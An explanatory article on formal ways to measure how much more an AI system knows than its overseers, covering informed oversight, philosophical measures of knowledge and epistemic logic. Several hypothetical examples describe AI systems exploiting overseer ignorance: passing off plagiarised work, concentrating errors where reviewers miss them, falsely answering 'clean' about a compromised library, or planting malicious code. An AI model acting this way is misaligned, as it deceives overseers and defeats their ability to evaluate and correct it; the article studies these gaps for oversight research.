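# Formal measures of how much more an AI system knows than its human overseers

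## Why it matters whether the overseer knows less than the system

In AI safety, oversight means judging what an AI system produces and deciding what to reward, approve or stop. The overseer is the person or team that does this, sometimes with help from software, including other AI systems. Most methods for training and controlling AI systems assume that the overseer can tell good output from bad. This assumption is less reliable when the system has an informational advantage, meaning that it knows or can work out something relevant to the overseer's judgement that the overseer does not know and cannot work out.

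Logicians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all tried to define what it means for one party to know more than another, often without AI in mind. Their definitions cover different questions, including whether one party knows more, how much more it knows, and whether the other party can find this out. Answering one of these questions doesn't always answer the others. A patient can be sure that the surgeon knows more about the operation but have no idea how much more, and someone buying a used car may be unable to tell whether the dealer is holding anything back.

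### What an overseer rewards

People oversee AI systems both during training and in use. A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare outputs and the training process adjusts the system to make highly rated outputs more likely. For AI agents in use (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes three main oversight practices: auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time, and steering. All of these methods depend on people recognising a problem when they see one.

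Ratings respond to what the rater believes happened. In an early experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes took the hand to be holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the case to motivate a formal model. They treat the true worth of a stretch of behaviour as a sum over the features that a person cares about:

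true worth = Σ (actual strength of the feature) × (how much the person values it)

The evaluator's feedback is the same sum, but with the believed strength of each feature in place of its actual strength. For the robot hand, the feature "ball grasped" has an actual strength of 0 and a believed strength of 1, so training reinforces whatever behaviour produced that belief. The error comes entirely from the evaluator's belief, not their values.

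### The informed oversight problem

A second camera angle would have settled the question about the ball. The problem is harder when the missing fact is about how the system produced its output. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a system that is asked to write an original novel and plagiarises a book that the overseer cannot find among all existing books. The overseer sees only the text, while the fact that it was copied is somewhere in the system's process.

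Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system can submit either its own draft, which is worth 6 to the overseer, or the copied book, which would be worth 9 if it were original but is worth 0 because it is a copy. The overseer has a credence of 5% that each manuscript is a copy, where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that behaves like a probability. The overseer's expectation for a manuscript is the average of its possible worths, weighted by credence, which is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 for the draft and 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 for the copied book. An overseer who honestly reports these expectations as ratings therefore rewards the system more for the worthless manuscript.

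More generally, an action a has a true value U(a), which the overseer cannot observe. The overseer therefore gives as reward the expected value E_H[U(a)], where H marks the human side's credences. A system trained to get high reward picks the action with the highest expected value under those credences. If the overseer knows everything relevant that the system knows, and draws the right conclusions from it, this action is also the best one as far as the system can tell. The informed oversight problem is that when the system knows something more, the action with the highest reward can differ from the one the system has reason to think is best, and training favors the former.

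An overseer can be more capable than the system it oversees and still be unable to evaluate the system's output. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes this problem with a strong agent overseeing a weak one. In one example, the weak agent finds one of a Sudoku puzzle's many solutions and submits part of it. The strong agent can also solve the puzzle, but most of the solutions it finds will not match the submitted part, so it cannot tell whether that part belongs to any solution. Another example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to run backwards. Suppose the overseer wants outputs of the function that come from inputs beginning with 111. The weak agent can easily produce one by picking such an input and applying the function, but to the overseer the result looks like any other string.

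According to jessicat, the overseer in such cases needs an estimate that is efficient relative to the weak agent, which roughly means that the agent cannot foresee the estimate's errors. Showing the overseer the agent's thought process along with its output helps only if the overseer understands something about how the agent thinks.

Training skews a system's mistakes towards those its overseer is likely to miss, so the overseer's ignorance does more harm than it would if the mistakes were random. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers using AI agents to do alignment research, argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers penalise the errors they see, so training removes those and leaves the rest. The paper also expects the agents to make errors unlike human ones and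 to produce solutions that rest on arguments humans cannot evaluate.

This kind of selection can make even a well-founded credence inaccurate. An overseer may be right that five per cent of manuscripts in general are copied, but the rate may be much higher among manuscripts that a system chose for their ratings. An overseer who realises this can mark down every excellent manuscript, but this also penalises original masterpieces.

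### Four things that "knows more" can mean

The system in these examples is ahead in several different ways, and a definition that suits one may miss another.

The simplest way for a system to know more than its overseer is to have more evidence. The evaluators of the robot hand saw the ball from only one angle and lacked a fact that a better view would have given them. Lang and Forré expect this to be usual in complex environments, where people only partly observe what a system did.

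An overseer can have all the evidence and still be unable to evaluate it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where the human can read every line but may not have the competence to judge whether the proof is correct. A system that can judge this has made a better inference from the same evidence. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano is most concerned with this kind of difference, and he warns that comparing two agents only by their empirical information about the world misses it.

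A system may also have skills that nobody can put into words, just as people ride bicycles without being able to say how they balance. Christiano describes a computation that searches through simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels on a set of images well, then runs that program on a new image. The program's record gives good reason to trust its answer, but the search need not have produced any explanation of why the program works. A system could share its evidence with the overseer or explain a proof step by step, but with a skill of this kind it may have nothing to share except more answers.

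In the examples of the plagiarised novel and the one-way function, one party knows more because it has access to its own workings. Whoever picked the input knows what it was, and the output does not show it. AI systems probably have only patchy access to their own workings, so either the system or its overseers can know more about them. A system that has copied a passage may be unable to report that it did so, while engineers can read internal values of a network that the network has no way to describe.

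### A patch that uses a library

A small example illustrates most of these distinctions. A system proposes a software patch, and the overseer must either release or withhold it. The overseer can check that the patch's logic is sound. But the patch also uses a library (code that somebody else wrote), and there is a 1% prior probability (the credence before any further evidence) that an attacker has compromised it. The system knows whether this has happened, but the overseer does not.

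A possible world is one complete way things could be, at least in every respect that bears on the question. The patch begins with four of them, since its logic may be sound or faulty and the library clean or compromised. By checking the logic, the overseer rules out the two worlds in which it is faulty. The system can rule out one more, which leaves it with the actual world. A loss is a cost that depends both on what one does and on which world is actual:

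| | Library clean (99%) | Library compromised (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release the patch | 0 | 1,000 |
| Withhold the patch | 5 | 0 |

Releasing the patch has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, and withholding it has an expected loss of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 units. An overseer with no other information should therefore withhold this patch and every patch like it, although 99 in 100 are harmless. One possible response to the informed oversight problem is to approve only what the overseer can fully check. As the table shows, this rule avoids the disaster but discards nearly all of the system's useful work.

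The overseer could ask the system about the library. But if training has rewarded the system for getting patches approved, it may well answer "clean" in both worlds, so its answer wouldn't help the overseer tell them apart.

Small changes to this example produce the other kinds of gap. If the overseer has the library's full source code, the malicious lines are visible but may be too well disguised for a human to notice, so the gap is one of inference. If the system reliably flags bad libraries but cannot report which features distinguish them, the gap is one of skill. If the system planted the malicious code itself, the gap is the overseer's lack of access to the system's workings.

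In the original version the advantage runs entirely one way, because the system can check the logic as well. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a similar case in which each side holds a piece. A person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant sees whether the code it has generated suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs for running the code are as follows, and not running it pays 0:

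| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. If the two could pool what they know, they would run the code only when it matched the version, for an average of 2.

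Garber and colleagues prove that when a human and an AI share the same payoffs and one of them knows everything the other knows, the better informed one can decide alone and lose nothing by it, even without knowing the full state of the world. Under those conditions, a system that knew everything its overseer knew could make the patch decision itself. But the main reason for having an overseer is that nobody can be sure the payoffs are shared. Narrowing the knowledge gap also does not always make an AI more deferential. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the human better information leads the AI, in optimal play, to wait for approval less often.

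### What to ask of a definition

According to Christiano, requiring the better informed party to have more accurate beliefs on every question is an unachievable standard, because even an agent who learns a true fact will almost certainly move in the wrong direction on some claims. Suppose a second system does not know the state of the library. It learns that the library's maintainer logged in last week from an unfamiliar country, and it raises its credence in a compromise from 1% to 20%. In fact, the maintainer had logged in while on holiday, and the library is clean. This system has all the overseer's evidence and more, but its estimate is further from the truth than the overseer's.

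So a definition has to be subtler than that, and there are five questions to ask of any candidate. The first is whether it gives an order or a number. An order can show that the system knows more than the overseer, and it may leave some pairs unranked, as it should for the person and the assistant in the file-deletion game. An overseer needs something more like a number to decide whether a gap is worth the effort of closing.

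It also matters which questions the comparison covers. Remembering every football result since 1900 gives a system no advantage over the overseer of a patch. The result can also depend on who makes the comparison. Christiano's formal definition, for example, compares two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of a third.

Under a definition that covers evidence but not inference, the overseer and the system count as equally knowledgeable as soon as the overseer has the library's source code, even if the overseer can't see what is wrong with it. Many definitions also start from the sentences that each party knows. A trained network consists of numbers, so somebody has to derive sentences from those numbers before such a definition can be applied.

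The less informed party may be unable to apply the definition in full. The overseer of the patch can calculate the figures of 10 and 4.95 from the prior and the costs, without knowing the state of this particular library. But to judge what the system adds, the overseer must also know that the system knows the library's state, and a system that has inspected the library may submit the same patch as one that is guessing.

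## Counting the truths each party knows

The simplest way to compare two parties is to count the truths each one knows. In the patch example, the overseer knows that the logic is sound. The system knows this and also the state of the library, so it seems to lead by two truths to one.

But an overseer who knows that the logic is sound can also work out that the logic is sound or the library is compromised, that the logic is sound or it is raining in Lima, and so on without end. The system can do the same, so both lists of truths are infinite. Mathematicians say that two infinite collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over, as the whole numbers can be with the even numbers. The two lists can be paired this way, so by this standard the overseer and the system know equally many truths, even though the system knows something the overseer does not.

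### Why a finite count does not help

Nick Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, argues against measuring knowledge by counting truths, even if the count includes only beliefs that somebody actually holds and a finite mind holds finitely many. An adult is less ignorant than she was at ten. But there are infinitely many truths, and taking away a finite number leaves just as many as before, so the number of truths she doesn't know is the same at both ages. That number therefore cannot be what makes someone more or less ignorant.

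It is also unclear what counts as one belief. If someone believes that her dog is in the garden, is her belief that it is not in Siberia a second belief or part of the first? Treanor also discusses the sentence "Because ice is less dense than water, it floats on water", an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. It contains the thoughts that ice is less dense than water, that anything less dense than water floats on it, and that ice floats on water. But the last follows from the other two, so it is not obvious how many beliefs a person who believes the sentence has.

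The philosopher David Lewis compared belief to a map. Any piece of a map that shows one suburb lying east of another also shows other things, such as their shapes or the street between them. Robert Stalnaker objected that this concerns only how a mind stores information, and that a single map can still represent many separate propositions. Treanor replies that the same difficulty arises for the propositions themselves, because none of them can be true unless much else is true as well. He does not claim to have settled the matter, and in his next argument he grants that truths can be counted.

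### Truths of different sizes

Suppose Smith travels the world and learns everything in a thirty-volume encyclopedia. Jones spends his life in a windowless room, pulling out a tape measure again and again and remembering every reading. He learns, for example, that it read between 55 and 56 inches on pull number 18,756,391. Jones learns at least one truth for every truth Smith learns, so by a count of truths, Jones knows at least as much as Smith. But Treanor thinks Smith clearly knows more.

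A defender of counting could answer that Smith's truths are only more important. Many epistemologists draw a similar distinction. They imagine an inquirer choosing between two doors. Behind one is the distance between two grains of sand, and behind the other is how stars form. She would choose the door with the stars. They conclude that inquiry must aim at something besides truth, such as significance, since both doors hide a truth.

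Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, replies that this follows only if both doors hide the same amount of truth. An inquirer would also rather learn that a man called Affan has a daughter and a son than learn only that he has a daughter, which shows only that she wants more truth. The sentence about stars likewise contains several truths, including that stars form from clouds, that the clouds consist of molecular hydrogen, and that they collapse. A sentence's grammar doesn't show how much truth it contains, either. Bertrand Russell pointed out that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs, though swigs vary much less in size than sentences do in how much truth they contain.

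This reply removes a reason to think that the two doors hold equal amounts of truth, and it is enough to rule out a plain count of sentences as a measure of how much more an AI system knows than its overseers. It does not prove that the stars hold more truth, and Treanor's verdict on Smith and Jones rests on intuition.

### Similarity instead of number

Treanor considers measuring knowledge by how far possible worlds are from the actual one. A person's knowledge rules out some possible worlds and leaves others open. Of two people, the one whose most remote open world is closer to the actual world knows more. Learning that electrons exist rules out some very remote worlds, while learning that a shirt has an even number of threads rules out only worlds much like the actual one. The model therefore explains why some truths add more knowledge than others.

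This measure fails for mathematics, however. A theorem is true in every possible world, so learning one excludes no worlds, and proving one would give a mathematician no lead over anyone else. The measure also implies that if the facts of microphysics settle those of chemistry, a person who knew all the microphysical facts would gain nothing by learning chemistry. It would therefore miss any lead that consists of better inference from shared evidence.

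Treanor's own proposal is that one party knows more than another when the picture of the world its knowledge provides is more similar to the world. One incomplete picture can resemble the world more closely than another, just as one portrait of a man can be a better likeness than another even if neither shows the year he was born. Because Treanor compares the world with a partial picture rather than a set of complete worlds, learning a theorem can make the picture more similar to the world.

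He presents this as a reduction of one problem to another, since nobody has a good account of similarity either. He also asks only for a ranking, which may not require amounts. One stone is harder than another if it can scratch the other but can't be scratched by it, and this could be true even if there were no amounts of hardness. The proposal gives an overseer little practical help, because comparing the two pictures with the world requires access to the facts the overseer lacks.

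### Miller's weather example

Treanor concedes that his proposal must answer well-known attacks on the idea of objective overall similarity. The philosopher David Miller made a closely related attack in the debate about truthlikeness, which concerns how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that, since there are eight planets, the claim that there are nine seems much closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine billion. The debate matters here because both an overseer and an AI system will hold some false beliefs.

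Karl Popper proposed that a theory is closer to the truth than a rival if it has all the rival's true consequences and more, with no extra false ones, or if it lacks some of the rival's false consequences but keeps all the true ones. Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another by this definition. Suppose a theory implies a falsehood f. Adding a new truth t makes the theory also imply "f and t", which is a new falsehood. Removing a falsehood g while keeping f also removes the truth "if f then g", which counts as true in standard logic because f is false.

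Tichý suggested counting mistakes about a few basic features instead. Suppose the weather has three such features, and today is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather makes one mistake, and a forecast of cold, dry and still weather makes three.

Miller's objection is that this count depends on the vocabulary. Call the weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or neither. People who speak of hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan weather can describe every state that the original vocabulary describes, but they count the mistakes differently:

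| | In the original words | Mistakes | In the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Forecast A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Forecast B | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Forecast C | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Forecast A is the best of the three in the original words and the worst in the new ones.

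The same change of vocabulary can also reverse the ranking when neither party believes anything false. Suppose Ann knows only that it is rainy and windy, while Ben knows only that it is Minnesotan and Arizonan. Each has narrowed eight possible states of the weather down to two. In the original vocabulary, Ann knows two basic truths and Ben knows none, since for all he knows it is cold, dry and still. In the new vocabulary, Ben knows two and Ann knows none, because she cannot tell whether the weather is Minnesotan or Arizonan without knowing the temperature.

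Logic alone gives no reason to treat "rainy" as basic and "Minnesotan" as derived, because the old words can also be defined from the new ones. For example, the weather is rainy exactly when it is either both hot and Minnesotan or neither.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies that remain open. One is that only words that pick out real divisions in nature belong in the count. It is hard to know which words these are. Evidence could help, for example if it showed that rain has causes and effects and Minnesotan weather as such does not, but anyone who wants to compare two forecasts must then investigate which features are genuine before comparing them.

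Tichý replies that the two vocabularies describe different possibilities. Forecast A differs from the true weather in one feature in the original vocabulary, but in every feature in the new one. If each possibility's identity depends partly on its relations to the others, the apparent translations are not exact and the two rankings do not contradict each other. But then two groups of forecasters could make corresponding forecasts in the same circumstances, and one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it, with no common standard for comparing them.

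Raclavský (2007) develops Tichý's side in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude (Against Miller's Translation Invariance Demand)*. He argues that Miller wrongly counts expressions instead of what they signify, which Raclavský takes to be structured ways of arriving at an object. A rejoinder, *Through a Glass Darkly* (2008), gives an example from mathematics. One can build the theory of order with either "less than" or "less than or equal to" as the basic relation, and the choice makes no important difference.

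Neither reply gives an overseer a count that can be used without further work. The appeal to real divisions in nature is plausible for rain and for compromised libraries, but someone has to defend the choice of features. Tichý's reply makes the result depend on a set of concepts, which is awkward if the overseer and the system classify things differently.

### Asking the system for a list

If people can't agree on how to divide up what a system knows, they could ask the system to do it. Alexander proposes this for arithmetic in *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*. He takes an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to be a deterministic machine that understands everyday English and obeys commands. By his definition, the machine knows a sentence if it would eventually list that sentence when told, "Enumerate all the EA-sentences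 which you know." EA stands for Epistemic Arithmetic, the language of ordinary arithmetic with an added symbol for "the knower knows that". The command's use of the word "know" doesn't make the definition circular, because the response depends on how the machine understands the word and not on anyone's definition of it.

Alexander shows why an ideal knower should not be modelled as a machine that answers yes or no when asked whether it knows a given sentence. Such a machine would answer every question after a finite time. If it accepted everything that follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and no falsehoods, one could use it to find out whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no machine can do for all programs. So a machine that accepts no falsehoods must fail to accept either some axiom or some sentence that follows in one step from others it accepts. Enumeration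 avoids this problem because the machine can go on deriving and listing sentences for ever.

This gives a definite set of sentences to compare with another machine's set, but the set is infinite for any machine that knows the axioms and draws even simple conclusions from them, so any two such machines have equally many sentences. If a sentence appears, the machine knows it by definition, but an observer can't confirm by waiting that the machine doesn't know a sentence, because one that has not appeared after a year may still appear later.

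Alexander notes that a human reader can apply the definition to machines but not to herself, so it gives a list of known truths for the AI but not for its overseer. The definition also assumes a perfectly obedient machine, an idealisation that he compares to a frictionless plane in physics. The system with the patch is not such a machine, because it may answer "clean" whatever the state of the library.

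### Benchmark scores

Fixing the questions in advance also gives a finite number. A benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems, does this, and the simplest benchmark score is the number of correct answers. *Knowing More (About Questions)* (Habgood-Coote, 2022) defends a similar idea in philosophy. It counts complete answers to questions that depend on the context, instead of beliefs or propositions.

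Using a fixed list of questions avoids the infinities, but which party ranks higher then depends on what is on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system correctly answers 90% of chemistry questions and 20% of questions about how its overseer's company works, while the overseer correctly answers 60% and 90%. On a test with 80 chemistry questions and 20 company questions, the system scores 76 and the overseer 66. With 20 chemistry questions and 80 company questions, the system scores 34 and the overseer 84.

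The ranking can reverse even if the test covers exactly the same facts. Suppose that a patch uses two libraries, P and Q, and that the overseer and the system know the following:

| | Is it still maintained? | Is it free of malicious code? |
|---|---|---|
| Library P | Both know | Only the system knows |
| Library Q | Only the overseer knows | Neither knows |

One examiner groups these facts by library, asks "What is the condition of P?" and "What is the condition of Q?", and gives a point for each complete answer. The system scores 1 and the overseer 0. Another examiner groups them by property and asks "Which of the libraries are still maintained?" and "Which of them are free of malicious code?" The overseer now scores 1 and the system 0, although neither party's knowledge has changed.

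If each single fact earns one point, the result is a draw, at two each. But this score also depends on which questions are listed, and using smaller questions doesn't avoid Miller's argument. Ann beats Ben by 2 to 0 on a quiz that asks whether it is hot, rainy and windy, but loses by 0 to 2 on one that asks whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. An examiner could instead weight each question by the harm a wrong answer would do, which makes the score depend on a particular decision.

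If the system knows everything that the overseer knows, it can give every complete answer that the overseer can, so no choice of questions can put the overseer ahead. Treanor mentions such cases of inclusion as easy ones, where it makes sense to say who knows more even if both know infinitely many truths, but he thinks they are too rare to help much. Even an adult who knows far more than she did at ten has forgotten some of what she knew then.

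## Comparing what two parties know in epistemic logic

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge, represents what a party knows by the set of possible worlds that party cannot rule out. It compares two parties only by whether one party's set contains the other's. One party knows at least as much as another if every world in its set is also in the other's.

This avoids Miller's problem with vocabularies, because a change of vocabulary relabels the worlds without changing which ones are open for each person. In the weather example, Ann has ruled out a cold, dry, still day and Ben has not, while Ben has ruled out a cold, rainy, windy day and Ann has not. So neither knows at least as much as the other, whichever vocabulary is used.

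### The definition

Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi, in *Knowing More* (2009), defined this comparison for two individuals. Baltag and Smets (2021), in *Learning What Others Know*, extended it to groups, and Baltag and Smets (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge*, studied what each side can know about its own position. They write A ≼ B for "A knows at least as much as B":

A ≼ B holds at a world w if, at w, B cannot rule out any world that A cannot rule out.

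They use this relation to define three others:

| Symbol | Name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A ≺ B | Epistemic superiority of A over B | A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not |
| A ≡ B | Epistemic equivalence | A ≼ B and B ≼ A both hold |
| A ⊥ B | Epistemic incomparability | Neither A ≼ B nor B ≼ A holds |

The better informed party is written on the left, which is easy to misread because the symbol resembles "less than or equal to". The party on the left has the smaller set of open worlds, and fewer open worlds mean more knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues put the better informed party on the right, writing a ≽ b for "b knows at least what a knows". One explanatory sentence in *Comparing Knowledge* swaps the two parties by mistake, but the paper's formulas and proofs keep the better informed one on the left.

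The relation can hold at one world and fail at another. An older approach to comparing two agents added the principle "whatever a knows, b knows" to the logic as an axiom. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, an axiom holds in every world, so every agent would know that b was at least as well informed as a, and a could never come to have a secret from b. When the relation can vary between worlds, one can ask which agents know that one agent knows more than another.

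If A ≼ B, then A knows every sentence that B knows. Baltag and Smets call this principle Knowledge Transfer. A party knows a sentence when it is true in all the worlds the party has left open. All of A's open worlds are also open for B, so any sentence true in all of B's open worlds is true in all of A's.

The reverse inference can fail. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a model in which b has all of a's open worlds and one more, but the extra world agrees with one of the others on everything the language can express. As a result, a knows no sentence that b doesn't know, despite having fewer open worlds. So a strict lead in this sense guarantees an extra known sentence only if the model contains no such duplicates.

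### A penny and a quarter

Baltag and Smets illustrate the relations with a closed box that contains a penny and a quarter. Everyone knows that the coins do not both show tails, which leaves three possible worlds, HH, HT and TH (penny first). Alice (a) learns which face the penny shows, Bob (b) learns which face the quarter shows, and Charles (c) learns only whether the two match. All three know what kind of fact each person has learned.

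| Actual world | Open for Alice | Open for Bob | Open for Charles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH | TH | HH, TH | HT, TH |
| HH | HH, HT | HH, TH | HH |
| HT | HH, HT | HT | HT, TH |

Suppose the actual world is TH. Alice learns that the penny shows tails and can infer that the quarter shows heads. Her one open world is among Bob's two and among Charles's two, so a ≺ b and a ≺ c. If the actual world is HH, Alice has ruled out TH but not HT, and Bob has ruled out HT but not TH, so Alice and Bob are incomparable. Charles knows more than either of them.

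Baltag and Smets also give a version in which both coins can show tails. Each of the three people then has two of four worlds open, whatever the coins show. Any two of the people are incomparable, and everybody knows this. So the extra shared knowledge that the coins do not both show tails is enough to put one of them ahead, because it combines differently with what each already knew.

### Why the better informed party may know that it is ahead

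How well a party knows its own knowledge affects what it can know about its position. Baltag and Smets work with three standards. Under the weakest, KT, whatever a party knows is true. S4 adds positive introspection, so a party that knows something also knows that it knows it. S5 adds negative introspection, so a party that does not know something knows that it doesn't.

In S5, each party's worlds fall into separate cells. If Alice cannot rule out a world v, she would have exactly the same worlds open in v. The table above has this form, since Alice has HH and HT open in both of those worlds.

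Under S5, a principle called Known Superiority holds: if A ≼ B, then A knows that A ≼ B. To prove it, suppose that A ≼ B holds at a world w, and take any world v that A cannot rule out at w. Since v lies in A's cell at w, A has the same open worlds at v as at w. Since A ≼ B holds at w, B cannot rule out v either, so B also has the same open worlds at v as at w. A's open worlds at v are therefore among B's, so A ≼ B holds at v. This is true for every v that A cannot rule out at w, so A knows at w that A ≼ B.

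Van Ditmarsch and colleagues had already proved this for individuals. It follows that if two agents know exactly the same things, they both know that they do.

The principle fails in S4. Baltag and Smets show this with another version of the coin box, in which Alice and Bob have positive but not negative introspection:

| Actual world | Open for Alice | Open for Bob | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
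| HH | HH, HT, TH, TT | HH, HT, TH | Bob |
| TH | TH | HT, TH | Alice |
| HT | HT | HT | Neither |
| TT | TT | TT | Neither |

In HH, Bob is ahead because he has ruled out TT and Alice has not. But he doesn't know that he is ahead, because he cannot rule out TH, where Alice would be ahead, or HT, where they would be equal. In TH, Bob would know that the coins do not both show heads. He doesn't know this in HH, but without negative introspection he cannot notice that he doesn't know it and so rule out TH.

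Baltag and Smets acknowledge that Known Superiority is easy to criticize as unrealistic. The same objection applies to AI systems if they have incomplete access to their own workings. Such a system could honestly but mistakenly report that it knows no more than its overseer.

### What a party that is behind can find out

There is no corresponding principle of known inferiority, even in S5, so an agent can know less than another without knowing it. In the three-world box, if TH is the actual world, Bob knows less than Alice but cannot rule out HH, where their knowledge is incomparable. Baltag and Smets compare this with hacking, where the victim typically does not know that someone else has gained access to all their information.

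Bob does know that Alice knows something he doesn't, because this is true in both of his open worlds. In S5, any party that does not know everything another party knows is aware of this. If Bob could not rule out some world v in which he knew at least as much as Alice, then by Known Superiority he would know this at v, so it would hold in every world he had open there. But those worlds include the actual one, where it is false.

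In HH, neither Alice nor Bob can tell that they are incomparable. Alice cannot rule out HT, where Bob is ahead, and Bob cannot rule out TH, where Alice is ahead. Each knows that the other has something to add but does not know whether they have anything to add themselves.

An overseer can be in the same position. If a fully introspective overseer does not know everything the system knows, it knows that it does not. But it may be unable to tell whether the system surpasses it or whether each knows something the other does not. This matters for who should decide, because the theorem of Garber and colleagues, under which the better informed party can decide alone when payoffs are shared, does not cover incomparable parties, such as the person and the assistant in the file-deletion game.

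In the patch example, suppose that the overseer has checked the logic and found it sound, and that the library is in fact clean. The system knows what it has inspected but the overseer does not, so each possible world must now also include a record of what the system inspected.

| What the system inspected | States of the patch the system cannot rule out | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and library | Sound and clean | The system is ahead |
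| Library only | Sound and clean, faulty and clean | Incomparable |
| Neither | All four | Incomparable |

The overseer cannot tell which row is actual, but in every row the system knows something the overseer doesn't, so the overseer knows that it falls short. In the last row, though, the system's only extra knowledge is that it has inspected nothing. Knowing that it falls short therefore gives the overseer only a weak warning, because the system may just be guessing about the library.

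If everyone knows that the system inspected both parts, only the first row remains, and the overseer knows that the system is ahead. Baltag and Smets prove that when one agent knows that another knows at least as much, this is common knowledge between them, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. The proof needs only positive introspection.

Learning who knows more can also eliminate the difference in knowledge. Suppose the actual state is TH and a reliable witness announces that Alice knows at least as much as Bob. Since this would be false in HH, Bob can rule out HH. He then knows the state of the box, and Alice no longer knows more than he does.

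Negative introspection is a strong assumption for human overseers too. An overseer who has never heard of attacks on software libraries does not know whether the library is compromised and is unaware of not knowing, so this gap in their knowledge could go unnoticed. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) develops a logic for this kind of ignorance, in which an agent may not know whether a proposition is true because it does not grasp what the proposition is about.

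### Several overseers together

A group may know more than any of its members. Its distributed knowledge is what the members would know if they pooled their information and drew every logical consequence. In terms of possible worlds, a world remains possible for the group only if no member can rule it out.

If TH is the actual world in the three-world box, Bob can't rule out HH or TH, and Charles can't rule out HT or TH. Only TH is possible for both, so together they know exactly what Alice knows, although she knows more than either of them alone. Similarly, suppose that a colleague of the overseer has inspected the library but can't judge the patch's logic, and everyone knows who has inspected what. The system knows more than either the overseer or the colleague alone, but only as much as the two of them together.

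If each member of a team knows nothing beyond what the system knows, the team can match the system's knowledge by pooling but cannot exceed it, however many members it has. By an axiom called Additivity, if A ≼ B and A ≼ C, then A knows at least as much as B and C combined. This is because A's open worlds are among B's and also among C's, so they are among those that B and C share. To exceed the system's knowledge, the team needs a member who has ruled out a world that the system has not.

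Giving two parties the same helper never reverses which one knows more, but it can make them equal. If TH is actual, Alice knows more than Charles, but once each teams up with Bob, both pairs know the state of the box. How two parties compare with a helper is also a poor guide to how they compare alone. In HH, Alice with Charles knows as much as Bob with Charles, yet Alice and Bob alone are incomparable. An overseer who matches a system when both can consult the same database may still lack something that the system knows without it.

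Baltag and Smets call a group member an epistemic free-rider if the rest of the group already has all of that member's knowledge. An overseer whom the system surpasses is an epistemic free-rider in their team of two, but may still be needed to make sure that the decision serves the right goals.

Real groups cannot always pool all their knowledge. Baltag and Smets note that expressing everything an agent knows may take a huge formula, and that the language may contain no such formula. They therefore model an act of "reading", in which one agent gains access to another's whole database. Afterward, the reader considers possible only the worlds that neither agent could rule out before, so it knows at least as much as the agent whose database it read. The effect on the reader's knowledge is the same whether the owner granted access or the reader broke in.

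### Falling behind while hearing everything

A party can also come to know less than the others even if it hears every message. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate this with a card puzzle. Anne and Bill each draw three cards from a pack of seven, numbered 0 to 6, and Cath gets the last one. Anne and Bill want to tell each other their hands openly, without Cath learning who holds any of their cards.

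Suppose Anne holds cards 0, 1 and 2, Bill holds 3, 4 and 5, and Cath holds 6. At first each knows only their own hand, so any two of them are incomparable. Anne then announces that her hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135 and 246. Every hand on this list except 012 contains a card that Bill holds, so Bill now knows the whole deal. Cath can rule out only 056 and 246, the two hands that contain her card. Bill therefore knows more about the deal than Cath does, although both heard the same announcement.

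Bill replies that Cath has card 6. Cath learns nothing from this, but Anne can now work out Bill's hand. Anne and Bill end up equally well informed, and both know more than Cath.

In this case, Cath knows that she has fallen behind. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues add that in longer exchanges, where the number of messages is uncertain, Anne may know that Bill has moved ahead while Cath does not. An overseer who reads every message between two AI systems could be in Cath's position if each system already has information the overseer lacks.

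### What the relation leaves out

The comparison covers every topic at once, so one irrelevant fact can change the result. If the overseer knows what she had for breakfast and the system does not, the system does not count as knowing more than she does, however much it knows about software. Baltag and Smets accept that it is hard for one party to know at least as much as another about everything, and in December 2025 they described topic-relative comparison as ongoing work. A modeller can already leave breakfast out of the possible worlds, as the patch example does, but someone must then decide which facts are relevant.

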